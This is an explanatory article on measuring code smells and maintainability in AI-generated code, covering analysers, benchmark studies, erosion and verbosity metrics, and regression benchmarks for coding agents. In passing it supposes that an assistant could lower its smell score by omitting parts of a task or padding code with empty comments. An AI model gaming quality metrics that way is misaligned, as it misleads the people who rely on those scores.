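Rerunning the tests after each turn shows whether the code still works, but not how much work the next change will take. A reviewer can judge how easy one function will be to change by reading it, but comparing two assistants or tracking a project with thousands of files requires a count. A count of code smells depends on the analyser and its rules, the code it runs on, what the researcher divides the total by, and what they compare the result with. Researchers have made these choices so differently that their estimates of the share of AI-written code with a smell range from 9% to more than 60%.

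### Seven warnings about one function

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a function that reads the customers from a file and gives a default name to anyone who has none. The assistant writes this:

```python
import json

def load_customers(path, default_name):
    file = open(path)
    customers = json.load(file)
    total = len(customers)
    if customers:
        return customers
    else:
        return []
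```

With its default settings, Pylint gives seven warnings:

| Pylint rule | What triggers it | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| `unused-argument` | The function never uses `default_name` | Yes, because customers without a name still have none |
| `unspecified-encoding` | `open(path)` leaves the file's text encoding to the computer's settings | Often, because a name like Zoë can come out garbled on another computer |
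| `consider-using-with` | Nothing closes the file | In a program that opens many files |
| `unused-variable` | Nothing uses `total` | A little, because it distracts the reader |
| `no-else-return` | The `else` after a `return` is unnecessary | Only as a matter of taste |
| `missing-function-docstring` | The function has no description | If the team writes descriptions |
| `missing-module-docstring` | The file has no description | Hardly ever |

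The unused argument is the most useful finding because it reveals a request that the assistant ignored. A test in which every customer had a name would not have caught this. Pylint flags the `else` but not a larger redundancy. The last four lines do the same thing as `return customers`, except in odd cases such as a file that contains only `{}`.

The number of smells found depends on which rules the analyser checks. Pylint's seven warnings drop to five without the two rules about missing descriptions. Pysmell, which looks for ten structural smells such as overlong functions and deeply nested containers, would find nothing. The figure also depends on the unit, since Pylint's result can be reported as one smelly file out of one, seven warnings per solution, or nearly 800 warnings per thousand lines.

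### From 9% to 61%

The simplest measure is the share of files or solutions with at least one smell. In *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023) gave the 164 HumanEval tasks to Copilot, Amazon's CodeWhisperer and ChatGPT, then ran SonarQube on the generated code.

For *Copilot-in-the-Loop* (2024), Zhang, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub in November 2023 for Python files whose comments or project descriptions credited Copilot. They found 171 files that Copilot had written entirely and 140 that it had written in part. Pysmell detected 687 smells in these files, but only 102, spread over 46 files, were in code that the researchers could attribute to Copilot. Copilot's chat could repair most of those 102 when told the names of the smells.

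In *Comparing Structural Quality of Code Generated by LLMs*, Sousa, Santos and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, DeepSeek, CodeWhisperer and Copilot generate 64 units of code based on open-source projects.

| Study | Code | Share with at least one smell | Most common smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yetiştiren and colleagues | 164 short Python functions per assistant | ChatGPT 9.1%, Copilot 11.6%, CodeWhisperer 14.6% | Names that break conventions |
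| Zhang and colleagues | 311 Python files on GitHub | Copilot 14.8% | Deeply nested containers |
| Sousa and colleagues | 64 units based on open-source projects | All four assistants 60.9% | Overlong functions |

The tasks explain part of the spread. HumanEval functions are usually too short to be flagged as overlong, which was by far the most common smell in the study by Sousa and colleagues, at 40% of the total. Zhang and colleagues' 14.8% is low partly because 140 of their files also contain human code. If Copilot wrote three clean lines in a long, messy file, the file counts as free of Copilot smells.

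Sousa and colleagues found smells in 43.8% of DeepSeek's units and 68.8% of CodeWhisperer's. These percentages fit 7 and 11 units out of 16, and with so few units, a gap of four could easily be chance.

The choice of rules can change the figure just as much for a single assistant. Kadam reports that Liu and colleagues found style and maintainability problems in close to half of ChatGPT's solutions to programming puzzles. Yetiştiren and colleagues' figure of 9.1% is also for an early ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues' analysers included Pylint and Checkstyle, which have many rules about layout and conventions.

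Even with the same tasks and the same analyser, the ranking of assistants depends on the measure. From Yetiştiren and colleagues' results:

| | Copilot | CodeWhisperer | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a smell | 19 | 24 | 15 |
| Total smells | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| SonarQube's estimate of the time to repair them | 172 minutes | 117 minutes | 134 minutes |

CodeWhisperer had the most solutions with a smell and tied with Copilot on total smells, but its smells needed the least repair time. Seven of them were "TODO" comments, which mark unfinished work, and SonarQube estimates that each takes zero minutes to repair. CodeWhisperer also solved the fewest tasks, so its low repair time doesn't mean its code was good.

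Some of the smells probably came from the benchmark. Code from each of the three assistants had five function names and two parameter names that broke SonarQube's naming rules, and the benchmark supplies these names in its prompts. Those seven smells make up more than a third of ChatGPT's total.

### Violations per solution in Java

We can't tell from a share of 15% or 60% whether a person would have done better on the same task. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compares four models with human authors on 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each task has a reference solution, written by the textbook's author or taken from a highly rated answer.

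Each model wrote one solution per task. The researchers ran three analysers on all the code: PMD, Checkstyle, and DesigniteJava, which looks for problems in how classes are designed and fit together. They counted every violation, so a rule broken in ten places counts ten times. For a set of n solutions with V violations in total,

violations per solution = V / n

and the increase rate compares a model with the reference solutions:

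increase rate = (model − baseline) / baseline

Falcon, an open model, averaged 27.571 violations per solution, while the reference solutions averaged 19.378. Its increase rate is therefore (27.571 − 19.378) / 19.378, or 42.28%.

About two thirds of the models' violations came from a single rule, on indentation. Paul and colleagues group it with other rules on the alignment and placement of code. The last two columns below leave out that group, using the averages they published for each type of smell:

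| Author | Violations per solution | Increase rate | Violations without alignment and placement | Increase rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 19.378 | | 8.228 | |
| Falcon | 27.571 | 42.28% | 8.382 | 2% |
| Gemini Pro | 31.406 | 62.07% | 11.846 | 44% |
| ChatGPT | 31.789 | 64.05% | 11.290 | 37% |
| Codex | 35.844 | 84.97% | 11.659 | 42% |

Codex goes from clearly the worst to slightly better than Gemini Pro, and Falcon ends up level with the human authors. An indentation rule typically counts one violation for each misindented line, so a program with a consistent but different layout can collect dozens of violations that a formatter would remove in a second.

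The results for DesigniteJava's rule against unused classes also look suspicious. Each model broke it about once per solution, and the reference solutions never did. Nothing else uses the class in a program written to solve one exercise, so the difference may come from how the researchers gave the files to the tool. With this type of smell also excluded, Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and Codex are 25–31% above the baseline. Most of the remaining gap comes from missing comments, unexplained numbers and long lines.

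Falcon's results deserve particular caution. Its averages for documentation, unused code and resource handling match those of the reference solutions to the last digit, which is unlikely to happen by chance over 1,000 programs. Only 47.0% of its solutions passed all their tests, compared with 74.3% for Gemini Pro.

Paul and colleagues also compared the gap across tasks of different complexity, measured on the reference solution. Violations rose with complexity in human code and in every model's code, and faster for the models. But the increase rate showed no clear link to complexity. Both findings can hold because, if human violations go from 10 to 20 and a model's from 16 to 32, the gap doubles from 6 to 12 while the increase rate stays at 60%. The paper's abstract reports a greater increase for more complex tasks, which fits only the absolute gap. The tasks were all fairly small, and the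 most complex reference solution had a cyclomatic complexity of 6.

The results by topic range from a 17% decrease for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) to a 139% increase for encapsulation (hiding a class's internal data from other code). These figures must come from a different count than the overall average of 19.4, because the reference solutions average fewer than seven violations on every topic.

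Smells were also a poor guide to correctness. ChatGPT's and Codex's wrong programs had slightly more smells than their correct ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini Pro's wrong programs had 10.6% more smells than its correct ones, while Falcon's had 26.1% fewer.

Of the four models, Codex dates from 2021 and the others from 2023, so the increase rates describe early assistants. The method is still useful because anyone can apply the same formula to a current assistant and their own project's code.

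### When human code looks worse

The human baseline can be worse than the model's code. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, ran SonarQube on Python solutions to puzzles from programming websites, comparing GPT-4o with people. When GPT-4o received only the question, its odds of a code smell relative to human code fell as the puzzles got harder:

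- Introductory puzzles: 3.57 times the human odds
- Interview-level puzzles: 1.3 times
- Competition-level puzzles: 0.67 times

Only the result for introductory puzzles is statistically significant, so the human disadvantage on competition puzzles may be due to chance. SonarQube also estimated that, at all three levels, the average issue (bug or smell) would take less time to fix in GPT-4o's code than in human code.

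The baseline is quite different from the one Paul and colleagues used. Theirs came from textbooks, whose authors expect others to read and learn from their code. People who solve puzzles on a contest website want a program that passes, and nobody will have to maintain it. The researchers' own example of a critical smell is a human solution that imports everything from a library and uses none of it.

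The odds also don't account for the number of programs in each set. At each level, the published percentages of smells for human code and for GPT-4o's three versions (plain, shown sample solutions, and specially trained) add up to 100%. The odds therefore compare total numbers of smells, which makes a set with fewer programs look cleaner. This may be why the specially trained version seemed almost free of smells on introductory and competition puzzles, since the researchers tested it on 480 questions from a collection of 10,000. When they ran 15 programs from each version, 7 of the specially trained version's programs passed, compared with 8 of plain GPT-4o's.

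*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is a much larger comparison, using 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from public GitHub projects. Three models wrote their own versions from each function's description and first line. The researchers ran Pylint on the Python code, PMD on the Java code and Clang-Tidy on the C code, leaving out rules about style, naming and documentation. The study extends the team's *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covered Python and Java and concluded that AI code was simpler but more repetitive than human code.

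For Python, the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Multiplying the number of functions by their average length gives approximate rates per thousand lines:

| Author | Functions with a warning | Warnings per function | Warnings per 1,000 lines | The same without `protected-access` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 1.50 | 118 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 0.65 | 95 | 92 |
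| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 1.12 | 198 | at least 190 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 2.02 | 279 | 227 |

Human-written functions had more warnings on average than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder. But the human functions were about twice as long, and they had far fewer warnings per thousand lines than DeepSeek-Coder's.

Human code clearly does better than AI code when one rule, `protected-access`, is left out. This rule accounts for 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human code. It flags code that uses a class member whose name begins with an underscore, which by convention marks the member as internal. Improta and colleagues note that open-source developers often do this on purpose. Some of these warnings may also be an artefact of the analysis, because the researchers examined functions one by one, and a method taken out of its class may seem to access the class's internals from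 outside.

Length also affects the number of warnings per function. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are shorter largely because they omit error handling, unusual cases and checks on their inputs. A short function that leaves out half the work gets few warnings and scores well on the maintainability index, a popular summary computed from a function's length, branching and vocabulary. All the models scored higher than the human authors on that index in all three languages, which the researchers attribute to function size. The researchers did not test whether the functions worked.

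The models also differ. In Java, 34.3% of the human functions had a warning, compared with 27.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder's and 69.9% of DeepSeek-Coder's. Whether AI code looks cleaner than human code therefore depends on which of these models the researcher tested.

### Counts for newer models

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, on 600 of the tasks that had given the older models the most trouble. Analysers produced 933 warnings about Claude's code and 947 about the human versions. The share of functions with at least one warning was similar too:

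| Language | People | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Claude's functions were also nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so Claude didn't reach the tie by leaving out as much as the older models did. In C they were 21% shorter. The older models' habits, such as giving functions inputs they never use, had largely disappeared. The exception was security, where Claude's code had more findings than human code.

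This is the best evidence that the gap in smells found by studies of older models has mostly closed for single functions. However, it covers only one model, with one attempt at each task and no check on correctness. The tasks are unrepresentative, but the researchers selected them by the warnings on older models' code, not on Claude's or the human code, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

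Some code smells are visible only in a whole program. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) counted dead components, interface pieces that nothing in the app uses, in 29 mobile apps built by several models. GPT-5 left 7.8% of its components unused, Claude Opus 4.6 19.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.4%. Claude's apps looked best but averaged 1,441 lines, more than twice GPT-5's 668. These figures are enough to rank the models, but without human-written versions of the apps for comparison, it is unclear whether 7.8% is good.

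### Whether smells are more than style

Much of what analysers count is style. Indentation produced most of the violations in the study by Paul and colleagues. They also summarise an analysis of 59 violations in code that ChatGPT had written for developers. Half concerned coding conventions, 37.3% concerned layout and readability, and only 11.9% broke rules that guard against errors. A team could remove most style smells with an automatic formatter and still have code that is hard to change.

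Removing the style rules doesn't remove every difference, however. Improta and colleagues removed them, and the most common warning about each of the three models' Python code was still an unused argument. Qwen2.5-Coder's code had 213,264 of these warnings, while human code for the same functions with the same inputs had about 27,000. An ignored input often means the function does less than described, as with the shop's default name.

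It is harder to test whether code with more smells takes more work to maintain. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that researchers usually infer maintainability from smells and broken coding standards and seldom measure the maintenance work. The evidence that warnings predict later problems is therefore indirect. Gama (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, cites research by Trautsch and colleagues in which programs that accumulated more analyser warnings tended to have more problems when they ran.

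Length could explain part of a link like that, since a longer program has more room for both warnings and bugs. Improta and colleagues found that human-written Java functions with more branches had more warnings, with a correlation of about 0.49, but it fell to 0.13 once they controlled for length. To show that smells cause extra work, a study has to compare programs of similar length.

It is easier to check whether developers agree with the tools. Paul and colleagues describe an experiment on five coding assistants in which two people reviewed a sample of the analysers' warnings. Both reviewers confirmed 62.7% of the warnings, 11.0% were false alarms, and the rest were less clear. The reviewers gave the same verdict 91% of the time, which is high for a judgement of this kind, although Paul and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that people rarely agree on smells. Agreement may well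 be lower when people have to find smells without a list of warnings, and a research review that Paul and colleagues cite found it to be low.

People also notice problems that the rules miss. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one complaint from the human review was that the comments seemed automatically generated and not meaningful. Paul and colleagues' rules penalise missing comments, so an assistant that filled its code with empty remarks could improve its score while annoying readers. The C++ patch described earlier, which split its warnings between two channels, would also pass a general rule set, because only that project's maintainers knew about `LOG_WARNING()`.

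A team can settle much of this for its own code. Two developers can mark which of fifty warnings from the existing project they would fix, and the team can switch off the rules that nobody would act on. For the shop's file-reading function, that would probably leave four of Pylint's seven warnings: the ignored default name, the missing encoding, the unclosed file and the unused `total`. The team should then run the same rules on human and AI-written code from the same project and report the counts per function and per thousand lines. It should include only code that passes its tests, because an assistant can otherwise lower its count by leaving out part of the task.

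## Measuring decline as an agent keeps extending its own code

Pylint's warnings about the shop's `load_customers` describe the function as the assistant first wrote it. If the owner then wants to load customers from a spreadsheet, and later from the online shop's order list, an agent can copy the function each time and change the line that reads the file. All three versions work, but a later repair has to be made in each one, as with the duplicated line in `remove_duplicates`. Code that separated reading a file from tidying its records would need only one repair.

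At first, a good design and a poor one pass the same tests and draw much the same warnings, so a single check can't distinguish them. The poor design causes no problems until the agent has to extend the code for the next request. Most benchmarks don't reveal the difference either, because each task starts from code that people wrote rather than the agent's own earlier code.

### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

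*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight steps called checkpoints, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a description and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new description and the folder as it left it, but not the earlier conversation, so it must work out its earlier design from the code.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches for code with a given structure, automatic replacements, and three more languages. An agent whose first version assumes Python everywhere has to rewrite a lot of code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

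The descriptions cover only what the program does when run. They include no guidance on how to organise the code, because that would make the design decisions for the agent. The agent sees neither the tests nor their results. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models this way, with a plain prompt containing only the instruction to write a program that solves the specification.

### Strict, isolated and core scores

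Each checkpoint has core tests, which check behaviour that the description mentions or shows, and further tests of error handling and less obvious cases. From the second checkpoint on, it also has regression tests, which are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues report three scores:

- Strict: the program passes every test, including the regression tests.
- Isolated: the program passes every test that is new at this checkpoint.
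- Core: the program passes the core tests.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% |

The best strict score, 14.8%, means 29 of 196 checkpoints. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

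Strict scoring is harsh because an early mistake also counts against every later checkpoint. Suppose an agent overlooks one unusual input at the second of five checkpoints and does everything else perfectly. Its strict score is one out of five, its isolated score four out of five and its core score five out of five. In ordinary work a user would probably report the bug and the agent would fix it, but here nobody tells the agent about it.

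A program can also pass most of its tests and still count as a failure. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on 35 of the problems. When the agents received only general advice about code quality after each change, their final programs passed 67% to 78% of the hidden tests on average.

On average across the 15 models, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last as the programs grew, and the cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Bad code may not explain all of this, since later checkpoints can require harder features and more code takes longer to read. The agents always continued from their own work, so there is no score for the same late checkpoint starting from a clean program.

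### Erosion and its threshold

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure the code itself in two ways. The first, erosion, captures a habit of adding every new feature to a function that is already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is one more than its number of branches. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

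The square root limits the effect of length. Doubling the complexity doubles the mass, but a function has to be four times as long for the same effect. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. For a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
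| Third | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

Only the third function exceeds 10, so erosion is 60 / (16 + 9 + 60) = 60/85, or about 0.71.

If the agent splits the third function into one part with a complexity of 7 and 16 lines and another with a complexity of 6 and 9 lines, their masses are 28 and 18. No function then has a complexity above 10, so erosion falls to 0, although all 11 branches remain. The program has improved if the parts do separate jobs, but not if a reader needs both to understand either. Erosion is 0 in both cases. The threshold also makes the score jump. If the unsplit third function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0, and one more condition would raise it to 55/80, or 0.69.

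This weakness shows up in practice. After every change, Chapados and colleagues sent agents a list of the functions with a complexity above 6. For three of their four models, erosion in the final programs was between 0.43 and 0.70 with general advice alone and close to 0 with the list. When the researchers recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were part of that caller, only 8–18% of the improvement remained.

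The improvement in the score was partly real. The number of branches in these three models' programs fell by 14–21%. When the researchers read 20 of the largest improvements by two of the models, they judged that 17 had divided the code into sensible, testable parts. Still, an erosion score near 0 greatly overstates how much simpler the programs became.

### Verbosity

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, such as checking for an empty list when the loop would do nothing with one anyway. A separate check finds duplicates by looking for blocks of code with the same structure. A line caught by both checks counts once. If a 40-line file has 6 flagged lines and 10 duplicated lines, and 2 of those lines are both, its verbosity is (6 + 10 − 2) / 40, or 0.35.

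### How the programs declined

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 functions with a complexity of 10 or more and ended with 23.7.

One of the worst cases is Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called `forge`. Its `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92. By the formula, its mass went from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version read them by hand, with a pair of branches like this for each of seven options:

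```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

Each pair works, and adding another is the quickest way to support a new option, but a short helper function could have handled all seven.

Verbosity grew mostly through copying. Duplicated code increased by 96% over a run, while the density of lines that broke the 137 rules barely changed.

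### Against 473 human repositories

To find out whether this is normal for growing software, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub. They took up to 30 commits from each project's history and used the latest commit to describe its current state.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
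| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Human-written projects decline too, and verbosity rose in almost as many of them as in the agents' runs. The agents' code was worse on average and seemed to decline several times as fast.

The speeds are hard to compare because each step for an agent is a whole new specification, while each step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which might contain one small fix or a year of work.

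The averages are a better guide, but mature repositories are an odd baseline for new programs. Their maintainers have had time to clean up the code, and projects that nobody could maintain are less likely to be in the sample. The agents wrote small command-line programs from scratch, and their prompt included nothing about quality. One overgrown `main` can dominate a small program's erosion score, as in the three-function example, but it would hardly affect the score of a project with thousands of functions.

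Popularity doesn't explain the gap, since projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33 for erosion and those with more than 10,000 averaged 0.37.

The verbosity comparison has a different bias, because Orlanski and colleagues aimed their rules at wasteful patterns they had seen agents produce. The rules probably miss some habits more common in people. Even so, only 18 of the 473 projects were as verbose as the average agent program. One of them was Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine learning library that keeps a separate, largely repeated implementation for each family of models.

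A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time, without knowing what comes next. Until someone does that, the finding that agents' code keeps getting worse in most runs is better supported than the claim that it is twice as eroded as human code.

### Asking for clean code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. Their "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as heavy nesting and very large functions. Their "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then clean it up. They ran both on three models:

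| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
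| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but its quality then declined at about the same rate, on average 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended a run with better code than it began with.

A better start still helps. GPT-5.5's average erosion was 28 points lower with the anti-slop prompt than with the plain one. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, losing that advantage would take more than 20 further checkpoints, and the longest problem has eight. However, some of the advantage comes from telling the agent what is being measured. The prompt warns against single-use variables, which the researchers also give as an example of verbose code.

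The strict score fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with the plan-first prompt. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.5, and each figure comes from a single run, so the loss is uncertain. Core scores barely changed with the plan-first prompt and fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points with the anti-slop prompt.

### Whether eroded code is harder to extend

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between the erosion of an agent's program and its pass rate at the next checkpoint, although a good measure of technical debt should predict worse results there. The correlation stayed weak when they moved the threshold to 8 or 12 or changed the weight given to length. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost.

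Chapados and colleagues ran a stronger test because they changed the erosion themselves. Their list of complicated functions nearly eliminated it, yet the final programs passed about as many hidden tests as before. The researchers suggest that these programs are too small for structure to matter much. They add that many failures come from misread requirements and overlooked cases, which also occur in simple code. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the rising erosion in SlopCodeBench makes an agent's later work less correct.

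### Models released since

Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund SlopCodeBench, runs a leaderboard for the same 196 checkpoints that includes newer models. These are its top four entries, which it ranks by isolated score:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
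| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 |

GPT-6 Astra's best strict score is three checkpoints above GPT-5.5's, a surprisingly small gain given how much newer models have improved on other coding benchmarks. The hidden tests include cases that the descriptions never mention, so an agent has to guess them. Some of these tests may be as unfair as the ones OpenAI found in its audits, in which case even a perfect programmer would score well below 100%.

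The new models' code isn't less eroded than GPT-5.5's either. GPT-6 Astra's code was less eroded at the higher effort setting (0.56) than at the lower one (0.70). Chapados and colleagues tested cheaper models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and found erosion of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 when the models were given no advice on quality, so models still concentrate code in large functions after several generations.

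### From single files to whole applications

Since length predicted trouble better than erosion did, how smells change as generated programs get bigger matters. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) examined both small and large programs with PyExamine, a static analyser for Python.

In a small-scale comparison, five models and human programmers wrote programs for 90 contest puzzles. The models' typical smell was the overlong function. Qwen3-Coder 480B, the larger of two Qwen models in the study, wrote 11 of these, and the human programmers wrote one. The human programmers' code had four cases of a smell that no model produced, a variable that belongs to a whole class although only some of its functions use it. These counts are small for 90 programs, and some of the models' long functions were failed attempts at hard puzzles. The analyser also raised false alarms, in one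 case because programs often used Python's ordinary `range` function.

For the largest programs, the researchers ran the same Qwen model in MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. MetaGPT built five applications, including a Pacman game and an online bookshop, from four prompts each. Functions with too many branches were now the most common smell. Related code was also often spread across different files, so the projects looked modular but were not easy to follow.

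Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a project's lines of code and its number of architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other. They call this the "Volume-Quality Inverse Law". But they used the total number of smells, not the number per line. If every project had exactly one smell per 500 lines, the correlation would be perfect even though the large projects would be no worse than the small ones.

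The experiment also provides little evidence about decline over time, although the four prompts for each application ask for progressively more features. Each prompt requests the complete program, so the results look like 20 separate projects rather than five that grew. The number of smells did not clearly differ between the four stages.

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to build ten larger programs averaging 16,965 lines. A person guided the agent through each project feature by feature. The researchers tested the features by hand and put functional correctness at 91%.

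Two analysers then checked the code for design issues. CodeScene reported 1,305, about 8 per thousand lines, and SonarQube reported 3,193, about 19 per thousand. Duplicated code, complicated functions and overlong functions were among the most common. The two tools overlapped on only 133 issues. SonarQube's count excludes 1,612 warnings, a third of its original total, that Kashif and colleagues removed as false positives.

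Without human-written versions of the ten projects for comparison, it is unclear whether 8 or 19 issues per thousand lines is a lot. The study does show that Cursor can produce a large, mostly working application whose design still needs an experienced reviewer. It doesn't show what happens in existing projects. Kashif and colleagues mention that He and colleagues found that complexity rose in such projects after teams adopted Cursor.

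### Long sequences in existing projects

Agents more often extend code that people started, and two benchmarks test whether that code keeps working over a long series of changes. The first, *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was originally released as EvoClaw and uses 98 development steps, or milestones, reconstructed from the histories of seven open-source projects. It includes a comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks, between giving agents the developers' code at the start of every milestone and having them continue from their own.

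Scores exceeded 80% when agents had a fresh start, but when they built on their own work, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both conditions used the same milestones, so harder late tasks can't explain the drop.

The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares those repairs with the old tests that the agent breaks:

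precision = (repaired + 1) / (repaired + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Suppose an agent makes 10 of 17 new tests pass and breaks 16 old ones. Recall is 10/17, or 0.59, precision is 11/27, or 0.41, and the score is 0.48. But an average milestone has 6,218 old tests, so this agent has broken only about 0.26% of them. Some tests also keep failing from one milestone to the next until the agent fixes the cause. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that most of the software stopped working.

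The stronger agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady pace to the end, but accumulating regressions held down their total scores. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran tests did worst.

The second benchmark, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers longer stretches of history. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the earlier and later version. One agent reads the failing tests of the later version and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent implements them. The two agents repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

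Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. This standard is demanding, since an agent that broke something in just 7% of its rounds would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time. The rules also barred both agents from running the tests themselves, which a developer's agent would normally do.

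Chen and colleagues compared the agents' final code with the developers' code on the tasks that the agents solved. The agents' code had the better Pylint score for 15 of the 20 models, but the developers' code had the better maintainability index against all 20. In these whole projects, the agents' code was usually more tidily formatted but more complicated. For single functions, Improta and colleagues had found that the models' code had the better maintainability index, but those older models' code was short partly because it left things out.

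The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people invest in structure and agents don't. But the developers' changes include months of work that no test checked, while the agents only had to make the tests pass.

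## Measuring what AI-written code does to real repositories

In benchmarks such as SWE-CI, an agent replaces the developers. In a real project, developers choose which tasks to give an assistant, edit what it writes and, as the SWE-chat sessions showed, delete much of it before committing. The effect on the code could therefore be better or worse than benchmark results suggest.

Suppose the shop's programmers start using a coding agent in March, and Pylint's warnings about their code rise from 200 to 300 by September. Before blaming the agent, they need to know which new warnings are in code it wrote and how many warnings they would have had by September without it.

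### Finding the assistant's code

Code doesn't reliably show whether a person or an AI wrote it, so researchers look for other evidence. Some assistants sign the commits they make, and some developers leave a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT". Projects that use Cursor often contain an instruction file called `.cursorrules`. But many people use an assistant without leaving any of these traces.

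*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of recent pull requests from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and treats this as a minimum. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that labels its own AI-written pull requests, which reached about 90% of the total by April 2026. The organisations differ, but public traces probably miss a lot of AI use.

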